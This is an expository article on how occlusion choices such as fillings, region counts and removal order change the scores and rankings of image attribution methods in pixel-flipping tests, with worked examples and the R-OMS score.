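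The bias also appeared with the dataset's mean colour, random colours, SLIC superpixels and several other convolutional networks. It was weaker with very large patches and with blur, but a blurred region still contains some of the original information. Jain and colleagues could roughly recognise the subject of a picture even after blurring all of it.

Part of the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer instead of dropping tokens, it still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, although dropping tokens worked better.

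Missingness bias can prevent a faithfulness test from distinguishing a network's own explanations from random ones. Jain and colleagues showed this with LIME, an attribution method that hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. They removed the highest-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed, which is close to an MIF test. On ResNet-50, they compared the network's own LIME maps with maps from a second ResNet-50, maps from a vision transformer, and random maps. The prediction changed about equally often with all four. On the vision transformer, removing regions according to its own maps clearly changed the prediction most often, while using random maps rarely changed it.

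The ResNet-50 result has two possible explanations. The black patches may have spoiled the test, or the maps themselves may have been poor, because LIME had also used filled regions to produce them. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, the test could distinguish its maps from random ones. This doesn't settle which explanation is right, because retraining changed both the model used to produce the maps and the model used to test them.

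Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example. A vision transformer correctly identified a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking:

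$$\text{bias}(f) = D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{\text{masked}} \,\|\, P_{\text{intact}}\right)$$

Here $P_{\text{intact}}$ and $P_{\text{masked}}$ are the shares of images that the model assigns to each class, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged. Suppose a model classifies half of the intact scans as healthy but 80% of the masked ones. With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

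Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so a model could misclassify many masked scans and still score zero. A shift towards "healthy" is also reasonable if the mask covers the tumour, but Sridhar and colleagues show that the shift persists when they avoid masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

Their results also suggest that built-in handling of missing features is not a complete solution. On one of their three medical image datasets, a vision transformer modified to ignore hidden patches scored 0.150, only slightly better than the 0.170 of the original model with black patches. On two tabular medical datasets, using the built-in support for missing values in XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, made the bias worse. The large improvement that Jain and colleagues found on ImageNet may therefore not carry over to other data.

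### Leakage through the outline

Filling a region can also remove too little information. If an experimenter fills the exact outline of a bird in a photograph with grey, the feathers, eyes and colours disappear, but the grey area still has the bird's shape.

Filling parts of an image with a solid colour can leave much of their information in place. Sokol and Flach used a classifier that identified an Eskimo dog in a photograph with a probability of 83%. They divided the photograph into segments that followed its edges and filled all but one with a solid colour. The probability was still 77% when each filled segment received its own average colour, but it fell to 9% when all the filled segments were black. Sokol and Flach explain that slightly different colours in neighbouring segments preserve the edges between them, which can be enough for a classifier to recognise the object. The averaged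 segments also kept their approximate colours, so the edges alone may not account for the full 77%.

Filling every segment with the same colour removes the edges between filled segments, but the border between the filled and visible areas remains. Blücher and colleagues suggest that this kind of leakage helps explain why their model stayed confident when they used SAM regions and simple filling. They cite Rong and colleagues, who described the effect in 2022 and proposed a test called ROAD to reduce it.

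Leakage can penalise an accurate map in a pixel-flipping test. If a map ranks all the parts of the bird first, MIF removes them and leaves a bird-shaped hole. A less accurate map that ranks scattered regions first leaves no such outline, so the score may fall more slowly for the better map.

### The same choices when occlusion produces the map

Occlusion-based attribution maps also depend on how features are removed. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight filling colours, setting the red, green and blue values to either zero or the maximum, and compared the highest-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed only slightly more than random maps would. The transformer's maps were necessarily identical because dropping tokens involves no colour, so their agreement is not in itself evidence that they were correct.

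In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) tested more of these choices on a practical problem, detecting floods in satellite radar images. Their dataset contained about 450 labelled images of 512 × 512 pixels from eleven floods, and their network classified every pixel as water or background. To compute an explanation map, they altered one region at a time and measured the average change in the probability of water over the area the network had identified as water, excluding the altered region. A region got a positive score if altering it lowered the average probability.

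The experiments used square patches 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, with and without overlap, and SLIC superpixels of matching sizes. Larger patches produced higher scores simply because they changed more of the image. Larger patches also mixed different kinds of content. For example, a large square over a narrow river covers mostly land, so its score cannot show whether the river or the land mattered. Small patches avoid this problem but take longer to test, because covering an image without overlap takes 4,096 patches at 8 pixels wide, compared with 16 at 128 pixels.

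The comparison of fillings used five replacements and kept the patches at 32 × 32 pixels. The images were divided into five groups, based mainly on how much water each contained, how the water was distributed, and the pattern of the relevance scores.

| Replacement | Pattern in the maps |
|---|---|
| Lowest value in the channel | mostly positive scores, with background above water in every group |
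| Mean of the background class | water supports the prediction in two groups and counts against it in three |
| Random constant based on nearby pixels | similar to the background mean, with more local variation |
| Patch from another image | similar to the background mean, with a stronger contrast between classes |
| The same pixels in shuffled order | high scores along the boundary between water and land |

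The network and images were the same in every row. Much of the disagreement comes from what the replacement values represent in a radar image. Water usually returns a weak signal and looks dark, so the lowest value in the channel resembles water. Replacing dry land with that value creates a false patch of water, which disturbs the prediction and makes the land appear important.

Schlegel and Hänsch then ran a deletion test on 44 images to see which maps were faithful, and met the same problem. They first removed regions by adding random noise, but the network classified the noisy regions as water whatever they had contained. So they instead replaced water with the image's average background value, and background with its average water value. They scored the result by the overlap between predicted and true water, where 1 is a perfect match.

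The lowest-value maps typically gave an area under this curve above 0.7. Removing the regions these maps ranked highest had little effect, which suggests that the maps were not very faithful. The background mean and the two replacements that behaved like it gave areas of about 0.6 to 0.7 in the three groups where their maps ranked background first. In the other two groups, where their maps ranked water first, the overlap dropped steeply to about 0.3. Maps from shuffled pixels gave areas near 0.7 in the two groups with the most water and near 0.3 in the other three.

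Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that maps which rank water above background agree better with the network's reasoning. The test itself may contribute to this result, because it replaces water with background values and then measures how much water the network still detects. They also warn that the good scores for shuffled pixels may be a coincidence. Shuffling breaks up small areas of water and mixes them with land, so the maps mark these areas as important even if the network is reacting mainly to the broken boundary. The deletion test then removes the same areas and the prediction gets worse, which makes the map appear faithful for the wrong reason.

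## Why the rankings contradict each other

In the flood-detection study, the filling affected both the maps and the test used to evaluate them. Measuring how much the test alone can change a ranking requires keeping the maps fixed and varying only the removal. Blücher and colleagues did this on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. They built 40 versions of the pixel-flipping test by combining four region counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000 superpixels), the five imputers described above, and two differently trained ResNet-50 networks.

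Blücher and colleagues ranked the same seven entries in each version: saliency, integrated gradients, a variant of each that averages the map over noisy copies of the image, input times gradient, LRP, and a random order. MIF produced 17 different rankings and LIF produced 23. In some versions the random order beat established methods. They point out that someone promoting a method could pick the version in which it does best.

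The counts somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a swap between two nearly tied methods at the bottom counts as a new ranking just as a change of winner does. Three separate pairs of near-ties are enough to produce eight rankings. The most frequent ranking was also the same for MIF and LIF. But the rankings also differed in the top places, which would change which method a researcher chooses.

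Blücher and colleagues then looked for the design choices behind the disagreement. They scored how closely each version's ranking matched the most frequent one, giving more weight to the top places, and correlated this score with each choice. The number of superpixels had a correlation of 0.57 for MIF and 0.53 for LIF, the imputer 0.57 and 0.41, and the model 0.23 and 0.22. Sorting the versions at random gave correlations that varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.16. Imputers have no natural order, so the researchers tried every possible order of the five and reported the highest correlation, which probably makes the imputer's figures too high.

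### Earlier evidence

Researchers had known about the problem for several years. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. They tested saliency, input times gradient, SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP that gives only positive scores. They also included an edge detector, which marks edges without using the network. They removed up to 100 single pixels, about a tenth of the picture, from each of the 10,000 test images.

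When the most influential pixels were removed first, input times gradient ranked highest with mean-colour filling and SHAP ranked highest with random colours. Removing the least influential pixels first reversed the ranking, and the filling made no difference. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition then came out on top, even though the edge detector uses no information about the network. SHAP was third and input times gradient last.

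Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons for the reversal. First, maps that resemble edge detection give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and filling those areas with the mean colour removes little information, so the output stays high. Second, input times gradient and SHAP assign negative scores to some pixels, and LIF removes these first. Removing evidence against a class should raise its probability, but on 59% of the images the network was already more than 99% confident, so the probability could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods did better than a random order.

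They also borrowed a check from psychological testing, where several raters score the same people and a researcher measures how well the raters agree. Here each image acts as a rater and ranks the attribution methods. Krippendorff's $\alpha$ compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

A value of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for MIF with mean filling after 100 removals. Without the edge detector, which consistently came near the bottom on MIF, it fell to 0.37, and with random colours to 0.13. The average scores over all 10,000 images still had very narrow confidence intervals. A benchmark can therefore have a stable average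 ranking that is of little use for deciding which map to trust for a particular photograph.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses this check, states that a metric should ideally rank the methods the same way on every image. That may be too strict, since one method could describe the network better on frogs and another on ships. Tomsett and colleagues did find that the scores depended on the class. They tested only one network on one dataset, and present their results as an illustration that such metrics can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are.

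In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) compared random masking with explanation methods on ImageNet, including Grad-CAM, which combines the network's last feature maps into a coarse map of a few large blobs. At first, the class score fell faster when they masked random pixels than when they masked the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Under the usual interpretation of the test, this means that a map with no information identified important pixels better than Grad-CAM did. The gap narrowed as they masked more of the image.

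They suspected that the pattern of the masked pixels was responsible. Random masking removes isolated pixels, as did the three best methods in their comparison, which all work at the level of single pixels. The methods that did worse removed connected areas. To test this, they took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and masked pixels at random within that set. This beat both plain Grad-CAM and fully random masking. Its advantage over Grad-CAM was greatest when about half of the set was masked and many masked pixels still had intact neighbours.

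Both the choice of region and the scattering of the holes therefore lowered the score. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the two effects, because scattering the pixels differently also changes which ones are masked. It's also unclear whether the scattered holes destroyed real evidence or merely disrupted the network's processing.

### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

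Because settings affect the ranking, an experimenter can choose them to favour a particular method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for settings that would do this for a method of their choice. They considered only options common in published papers: three batch sizes, three fillings (two kinds of random noise and a blur), and attributions with or without normalisation. All their tests removed the most influential pixels first.

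On MNIST, changing the filling was enough. With uniform noise, saliency had the best area, 20.23, ahead of KernelSHAP (another estimate of Shapley values) at 23.94 and LRP at 25.19. With blur, LRP won with 19.31, and saliency had 22.96. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
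| no method (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row. The margins in the last two rows are small, but a paper that reports only one set-up would still rank one method first.

The attack worked less well on ImageNet. Saliency ranked first with the starting settings and all three manipulated ones, so the search changed only the size of its lead. That lead was almost 20 points with the settings chosen to favour saliency and less than half a point with those chosen to favour KernelSHAP. The ImageNet experiment used only 100 images and one network, ResNet-18, so it doesn't show that rankings on larger photographs are generally harder to manipulate.

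Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank as a remedy. The experimenter runs every acceptable combination of settings, ranks the methods under each, and averages the ranks. A method then has to do well across many settings, so nobody can make it look best by picking a favourable one. Averaged over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41, where lower is better. The standard deviations were 0.14, 0.31 and 0.30, so LRP and KernelSHAP are practically tied.

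The ImageNet results are hard to reconcile with the manipulation experiment. Saliency had the worst mean rank on ImageNet, but it won all four comparisons reported in that experiment. If Saliency loses in many other settings, the search for settings that favour LRP should have found one.

The paper also discusses drawbacks of this remedy. Computation grows with every method and setting, the ranks depend on which methods are compared, and someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable. A researcher could manipulate that decision too, for example by including three kinds of noise and only one kind of inpainting.

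Unlike some other studies, *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) concludes that the filling and the size of the removed regions change the scores but have only a limited effect on the ranking. It compares eight methods on ImageNet, varying the filling and removing either single pixels or 9 × 9 regions. For ResNet-50, deletion scores with mean filling and with random noise had a rank correlation of 0.97. The lowest correlation between any two deletion settings was 0.87, and for insertion it was 0.78.

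This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The check follows Tomsett and colleagues, who correlated scores across images for one method at a time. A high correlation means that images with high scores under one filling tend to have high scores under the other, but two methods could still change places in the ranking. Tomsett and colleagues also found much lower correlations, between 0.57 and 0.77, when they compared mean filling with random colours on CIFAR-10. Finally, mean colour, noise and blur all add no recognisable content, whereas the fillings that moved integrated gradients between first and last place in Blücher and colleagues' experiment were pieces of other photographs and the output of a diffusion model.

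### Interactions between features

The removal order and the imputer can each change a ranking, and changing one at a time separates their effects. In the small comparison by Blücher and colleagues, integrated gradients ranked first on most-influential-first (MIF) removal and last on least-influential-first (LIF) removal when they filled the gaps from training images. With diffusion filling, it ranked last on MIF and first on LIF. Changing only the removal order therefore reversed its rank with either imputer.

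An additive model could not have produced this reversal. As shown above, its MIF and LIF add up to $v(N) + v(\emptyset)$ for every map, so the two measures rank all maps identically, even after averaging over many images. If MIF and LIF disagree under the same imputer, the features must interact in at least some of the images, unless the disagreement is noise from random filling.

In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) studied the same question for models that predict a number. They derived a formula that splits the area into the effects of single features and the effects of their interactions. They also showed that sorting features by their Shapley values doesn't always give the best order for the test, as happened on LIF in the three-feature example. It does give the best order for an additive model, and for any model whose output is an increasing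 function of an additive score, such as logistic regression.

That last case matters because most benchmarks record a probability. Suppose features P, Q and R independently add 3, 2 and 1 to a network's logit, which is 0 for the empty image. The only rival class always has a logit of 0. One map incorrectly swaps P and Q in its ranking, and another swaps Q and R.

| Ranking | MIF, logit | LIF, logit | MIF, probability | LIF, probability |
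|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R (correct) | 2.50 | 3.50 | 0.795 | 0.861 |
| Q, P, R | 2.75 | 3.25 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| P, R, Q | 2.75 | 3.25 | 0.833 | 0.858 |

The correct order scores best in every column, as Hama and colleagues' result requires. The two flawed maps tie on the logit, where each pair of areas adds up to 6. On the probability, MIF ranks the map that swaps the top two features higher, while LIF ranks the other higher. The network's features don't interact on the logit scale, and the conversion to a probability creates the conflict. Real attribution maps are imperfect, so MIF and LIF can rank two of them differently even though both rank the perfect map first.

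Wang and Wang note that recording accuracy can also mislead, even for a linear model, because a feature may matter equally to a rival class. Suppose one pixel adds 5 to both the correct class and its rival, a second adds 2 to the correct class only, and the rival has a constant score of 1. The correct class scores 7 and the rival 6. Removing the first pixel lowers the scores to 2 and 1, so the prediction stays correct. Removing the second instead leaves them at 5 and 6, so the prediction becomes wrong. Accuracy therefore falls only when the pixel that contributes less to the correct class is removed.

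In photographs, many interactions are between neighbouring pixels. Suppose an image is made of 100 patches of four pixels each, and the network can use a patch only if all four pixels are visible. Removing 100 scattered pixels, one from each patch, destroys all the evidence, while removing 25 whole patches leaves three quarters of it. Adding the same 100 scattered pixels to an empty image restores none of the evidence, while adding 25 whole patches restores a quarter. A map that ranks scattered pixels highest therefore does well on deletion, and a map that ranks connected areas highest does well on insertion.

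Vandersmissen and Oramas's results fit this pattern closely. They used the same mean filling for both tests, so insertion was equivalent to LIF. Four of their eight methods, including RISE and Grad-CAM, produce coarse maps with large connected areas. These methods ranked in the top four on insertion and the bottom four on deletion. Integrated gradients, whose maps are sparse and grainy, had the best deletion score and the second-worst insertion score.

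They then blurred the maps of the two grainiest methods, which spread the high scores over neighbouring pixels but used no new information about the network. SmoothGrad's insertion score improved from 0.387 to 0.565, while its deletion score worsened slightly, from 0.101 to 0.109. For integrated gradients, insertion improved from 0.500 to 0.550 and deletion worsened from 0.059 to 0.134. The two tests therefore partly measure a map's texture, which a researcher can change with a standard image filter.

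Vandersmissen and Oramas also report that, for each method, images with good insertion scores tended to have bad deletion scores, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.72. They take this as a sign that the two measures define a good explanation in opposite ways. But differences in how fragile the images are could produce the same correlation. If the network stays confident about a photograph even when much of it is filled in, the area under the confidence curve is large in both tests, which is a good score for insertion and a bad one for deletion.

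### The imputer changes what a feature is worth

Removing every interaction would still leave the disagreement between imputers. Consider a model with two pixels and no interactions:

$$f(x) = x_A + 2x_B$$

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and in one image $x_A = 0.9$ and $x_B = 0.6$. The model's output is $x_A + 2x_B = 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1$. If the experimenter fills removed pixels with black, removing A lowers the output by 0.9 and removing B lowers it by 1.2, so a faithful map should rank B first. If the experimenter fills them with mid-grey (0.5) instead, removing A lowers the output by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and removing B lowers it by 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2, so a faithful map should rank A first.

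With black filling, removing A and then B gives outputs of 2.1, 1.2 and 0, with a mean of 1.1. Removing B first gives 2.1, 0.9 and 0, with a mean of 1.0. With grey filling, the empty image has an output of 1.5, so removing A first gives 2.1, 1.7 and 1.5, and removing B first gives 2.1, 1.9 and 1.5.

| Filling | Map's ranking | MIF (lower is better) | LIF (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | A, B | 1.1 | 1.0 |
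| Black | B, A | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Grey | A, B | 1.767 | 1.833 |
| Grey | B, A | 1.833 | 1.767 |

MIF and LIF agree under each filling, as they must for an additive model. Their sum is 2.1 in both black rows and 3.6 in both grey rows. An experimenter who used only one filling would see the two measures agree and have no sign that another filling would reverse the result.

The ranking changes at a filling value of 0.3, where each pixel contributes 0.6. B ranks first with any darker filling, and A with any lighter one. The filling can also change the sign of the contributions. With white filling, A contributes −0.1 and B contributes −0.8, so both pixels count as evidence against the output, although the model and the image have not changed.

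Attribution methods contain a similar choice, which determines the winner in this example. The gradient is 1 for A and 2 for B at every point, so saliency always ranks B first. Input times gradient measures contributions relative to black and gives 0.9 and 1.2. Integrated gradients measures them relative to a reference image and gives 0.4 and 0.2 if that image is grey. If the test also filled pixels with grey, this version of integrated gradients would win and the other two methods would lose, although all three compute their scores correctly. Wang and Wang make a related point about linear models. A map of the weights shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, while a map of weight times value shows how much each pixel adds, so it is unfair to judge both by a test of added value.

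In a deep network, the imputer can also change which features interact, because two regions may be redundant when removed pixels are filled in one way but not when they are filled in another. Reversing the removal order therefore isolates the effect of interactions only for the imputer in use.

### Whether the disagreement is an error

In the linear example, both rankings are correct, because B adds more to the output than A relative to black but less relative to grey. Calling one pixel "more important" is therefore incomplete without saying what value replaces it. Some applications have a natural replacement. In a flood detector, for example, replacing water with typical dry land shows how the output would change if the area were not flooded. A patch of fur in an ImageNet photo has no such natural replacement, and benchmark papers usually treat the choice of filling as a technical detail.

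MIF and LIF can also disagree because they measure different things. Vandersmissen and Oramas distinguish pixels whose removal does the most damage from pixels that contribute most when seen alone. The first kind matters to a radiologist who wants to know which part of a scan is necessary for a diagnosis, and the second to one who wants the smallest part that is sufficient for it. A map that does well for one purpose may do badly for the other.

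But this defence doesn't cover every contradiction. Missingness bias is a real property of the network, but few people who ask why it recognised a flatworm want to know how it reacts to black squares. Wang and Wang argue that no existing filling is free of information, so every version of the test has some of this error. Other disagreements are noise, as when two nearly tied methods change places in a sample of 100 images.

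Averaging over settings, as in the Mean Resilience Rank, makes sense if each setting gives a noisy measurement of the same quantity, because independent errors tend to cancel out. It works badly if the settings measure different quantities. In the linear example, the two maps tie when their ranks are averaged over black and grey, even though each map is exactly right for one filling and wrong for the other.

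## The R-OMS score: comparing occlusion strategies through the model

Averaging over settings weights them all equally, including any that measure something different from the rest. Blücher and colleagues instead sought a score for each occlusion strategy that would let researchers tell in advance which settings are likely to agree. Computing it requires no attribution map, only hiding random parts of the image and measuring how much of the classifier's confidence in its original prediction remains.

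Blücher and colleagues call this the reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score. An input is outside a model's scope if the model's output for it is unreliable. Despite the name, a high R-OMS is good, because they take it to mean that the filled images are still within the model's scope.

### Confidence in the original class

Let $\hat c$ be the class with the highest probability for the intact image. After an experimenter has hidden $s$ of the $n$ regions, the score is the average probability of that class over all sets $S$ of regions that could remain visible:

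$$\text{R-OMS}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{|S| = n-s}\left[f_{\hat c}(x_S)\right]$$

A common and simpler check for unusual inputs is the maximum softmax probability, which is the model's probability for whichever class it now ranks first. Blücher and colleagues use it as a comparison and call it the no-reference score, or NR-OMS, because it ignores what the model predicted for the intact image:

$$\text{NR-OMS}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{|S| = n-s}\left[\max_c f_c(x_S)\right]$$

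For a single filled image, the two scores are equal as long as the predicted class stays the same. If the class changes, the no-reference score is higher because it is computed for the new class.

Several of the imputers described above can cause such a change. Suppose a network assigns "dog" a probability of 0.90 when shown an intact photograph of a dog. With half the regions grey, it assigns 0.70 to "crossword puzzle" and 0.10 to "dog". R-OMS is 0.10 and the no-reference score is 0.70, so a confident mistake counts as a fairly reliable prediction under the no-reference score.

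The extreme case is an image that contains only filling. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, gave such images to a ResNet-50, which assigned some of them to a class with high probability. The no-reference score would be high for those images, although nothing of the original is left.

R-OMS avoids this error but cannot distinguish a network that has become unsure from one that has confidently switched to another class. In the dog example, R-OMS would still be 0.10 if the network had left 0.10 for "dog" and spread the remaining 0.90 thinly over many other classes.

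### Why its area is the random-order score

Plotting R-OMS against the fraction of the image hidden gives a curve, and the area under that curve is the random-order score. In a random-order test, every order of removal is equally likely. After $s$ removals, every set of $n-s$ features is therefore equally likely to be the visible one, and the expected output at that step is R-OMS($s$). Averaging over the steps gives

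$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\text{AUC}[\pi]\right] = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{s=0}^{n} \text{R-OMS}(s)$$

where $\pi$ is a random order. The features may interact in any way, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. In the three-feature example, the R-OMS curve is 1, 0.717, 0.4 and 0, and its mean is the 0.529 calculated earlier.

Researchers had therefore been measuring this number for years as a baseline. Tomsett and colleagues scored every image with 100 random pixel orders and used the mean as the level an attribution method should beat. Blücher and colleagues use the same number to describe the occlusion strategy. A benchmark that already includes a random order provides the score without extra computation.

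### What the score shows about occlusion strategies

Blücher and colleagues tested which decisions matter most by varying the imputer, the model, and the number and shape of the regions. They varied each between extremes, such as flat colour and a diffusion model for the imputer. They recorded the largest gap in R-OMS that each decision produced and summarised the gaps across experiments with an interquartile range.

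| Design choice | Interquartile variation in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Imputer | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Shape of regions | 0.037 |

The imputer comes out well ahead, but the exact values deserve less weight. An interquartile range of gaps measures how much the gaps vary, not how large they are. The values also depend on which options were included, and the figure for the model comes from only five set-ups.

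The comparison of shapes divided each image into about 75 regions, to separate the effect of shape from the effect of the number of regions. It covered squares, two versions of SLIC, one with more flexible borders than the other, and the object outlines of SAM. The imputers differed least from one another with SAM regions. Blücher and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SAM is generally not worth the computation it requires, and that it can even do harm when combined with diffusion filling.

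Diffusion filling had the highest R-OMS on both versions of ResNet-50. Filling from training images scored low, which Blücher and colleagues attribute to the conflict between the inserted and original content.

Mean-colour filling shows why the score has to involve the model. The two versions of ResNet-50 reacted very differently to the same filled pictures. Any measure based only on the pictures would have rated the filling the same for both. R-OMS gives it a low score for one network and a much higher one for the other, and an experimenter can compute these scores without knowing how either network was trained.

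Two comparisons support the match, mentioned above, between diffusion filling and token dropping in a vision transformer. The first is between their R-OMS curves. Two strategies could have the same score while affecting the network differently, so Blücher and colleagues also compared the network's internal activations for the visible patches with its activations for the intact image. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

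The second comparison makes the agreement more convincing but does not prove that the two strategies have the same effect, because each similarity is measured against the intact image. Two sets of activations could each have a similarity of 0.8 to the original but as low as 0.28 to each other, if they differ from the original in opposite directions. Comparing diffusion directly with token dropping would show whether their effects are the same.

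### Sorting the 40 set-ups

Blücher and colleagues then sorted the 40 set-ups from the previous section by their R-OMS. Many of the conflicting rankings fell into groups. MIF rankings were fully consistent when the score was high. LIF rankings were most consistent at medium scores, and the top of the LIF rankings was also consistent at low scores.

Part of the explanation is how much room each measure has to separate good maps from bad ones. If random removal lowers the output almost at once, the area under its curve is already small, and even a perfect map can hardly reduce it further under MIF. If the output stays high under random removal, LIF has the same problem, because a good map cannot keep it much higher. In either case, small errors can change the ranking.

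When occlusion strategies had low R-OMS scores, the random order consistently beat established methods on both measures. Blücher and colleagues take this as confirmation that such strategies are unreliable. The scattered holes that Wang and Wang studied could explain the MIF result, since random removal breaks up more of the image and so lowers the output faster. But they cannot also explain the LIF result, because the output is supposed to stay high there and the same effect should make the random order do worse.

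The confirmation also assumes that the established methods should beat the random order. This is plausible for LRP, but less so for input times gradient with signed values, which was barely better than random in the main benchmark by Blücher and colleagues. For a method that weak, falling below the random order may be the correct result.

### How strongly the score predicts agreement

To put a number on the grouping, Blücher and colleagues compared each ranking with a reference using the normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from research on search engines. It gives each item a value, or gain, that is larger the higher the item belongs in the list. It then divides each gain by a factor that grows with the position where the item actually appears:

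$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i g_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i g_i^* / \log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gain of the item in position $i$ and $g_i^*$ is the gain of the item that belongs there. A perfect match scores 1. Mistakes near the top lower the score more because the factor rises fastest there. If the seven entries in the benchmark have gains of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, swapping the top two lowers the nDCG to 0.973, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.998. This emphasis on the top suits a benchmark, since most readers want to know which method won.

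The researchers correlated the nDCG of the 40 rankings with R-OMS and with the no-reference score. They did the same for each design choice, as reported in the previous section.

| Variable | MIF | LIF |
|---|---|---|
| R-OMS | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| No-reference score | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Number of regions | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The difference between R-OMS and the no-reference score supports the decision to follow the original class. For LIF, the no-reference score did no better than random sorting.

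R-OMS predicts agreement between rankings well on MIF but less well on LIF, where the number of regions is a better predictor. Correlation also describes the LIF results poorly, because it measures a steady rise or fall, and the LIF rankings agreed most in the middle of the range.

R-OMS has an advantage over the individual design choices in this comparison because it responds to the imputer, the number of regions and the model at once. A fairer test would compare it with a prediction based on all three together. Blücher and colleagues argue that R-OMS is still more useful in practice because it gives the set-ups a natural order, which imputers lack.

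The random order also appears on both sides of the correlation, because its area is the R-OMS score and it is one of the seven ranked entries. When it ranks above established methods at low scores, the ranking agrees less with the reference. Repeating the calculation without the random entry would show how well R-OMS predicts agreement among the attribution methods.

The reference is only the most frequent ranking. MIF and LIF share it, which is some evidence in its favour, but with 17 different MIF rankings, it could in principle have occurred as few as three times. It also depends on which set-ups the researchers included. The high-scoring set-ups all gave the same MIF ranking, so including them added many votes for one ranking. Adding several kinds of noise to the five imputers might have produced a different reference. The 0.79 therefore shows that R-OMS predicts whether a set-up will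 agree with the reference, but it doesn't show that the reference ranks the methods correctly.

### Whether a high score means a reliable test

Blücher and colleagues describe R-OMS as a measure of how reliable the model's output is for filled images and, in their conclusion, as a measure of how much information about the original the model can still extract from those images. A pixel-flipping test needs reliable outputs, but it also has to remove information, so a high score can be a bad sign.

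If an imputer put every removed pixel back unchanged, the model's confidence would never drop, and R-OMS would equal its confidence in the intact image. Every attribution map would get the same MIF and the same LIF, so the test would be useless. None of the five imputers is that extreme, and in the experiments MIF separated the methods more clearly when R-OMS was high. But cv2 can come close to that extreme when the regions are small.

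Picard and colleagues describe how a realistic imputer could do the same on a larger scale. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. A faithful map would rank the snow first, so an MIF test would remove it first. A diffusion model that fills the gap from its surroundings would put snow back, so the classifier would stay confident and the faithful map would get a bad score. When the test then removed the dog, the diffusion model would fill that gap with snow too, adding to the evidence for a husky. Random removals would lower the classifier's confidence just as little, so R-OMS would be high.

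In another of their examples, one map marks random pixels and the other marks a more structured set. Diffusion filling restores the same content in both images, and Picard and colleagues conclude that the maps would receive similar deletion scores. A researcher could not tell from the scores that one map was random.

The outline of an object-shaped region can also raise R-OMS by leaking information about the object. If the network recognises a bird from a bird-shaped hole, its higher confidence means that the occlusion has failed to remove that information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, the paper by Rong and colleagues that introduced ROAD, reports that such leakage strongly affects test results.

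A low score is also ambiguous, because confidence should fall when evidence disappears, even if the filling causes no artefacts. For example, a network might give its class a probability of 0.9 when it sees enough evidence and 0 otherwise. An imputer that removes features perfectly would still bring that probability to 0 once too little evidence remained.

| What the network needs to see | R-OMS with perfect removal |
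|---|---|
| Two particular regions together | 0.30 |
| One particular region | 0.45 |
| Either of two regions | 0.60 |

The score doubles from the top row to the bottom row because the evidence is distributed differently. This can affect comparisons between networks, but it cannot explain differences between imputers on the same photographs and network, where the available evidence is fixed. The newer ResNet-50 may keep its confidence partly because it ignores grey patches and partly because it has learned to use more of the image, so losing a few regions matters less.

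The number of classes also affects R-OMS. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so hiding a Pomeranian's face may reasonably change the network's prediction to a similar breed. R-OMS treats this the same as a change to "crossword puzzle", although only the second suggests that the filling itself is responsible.

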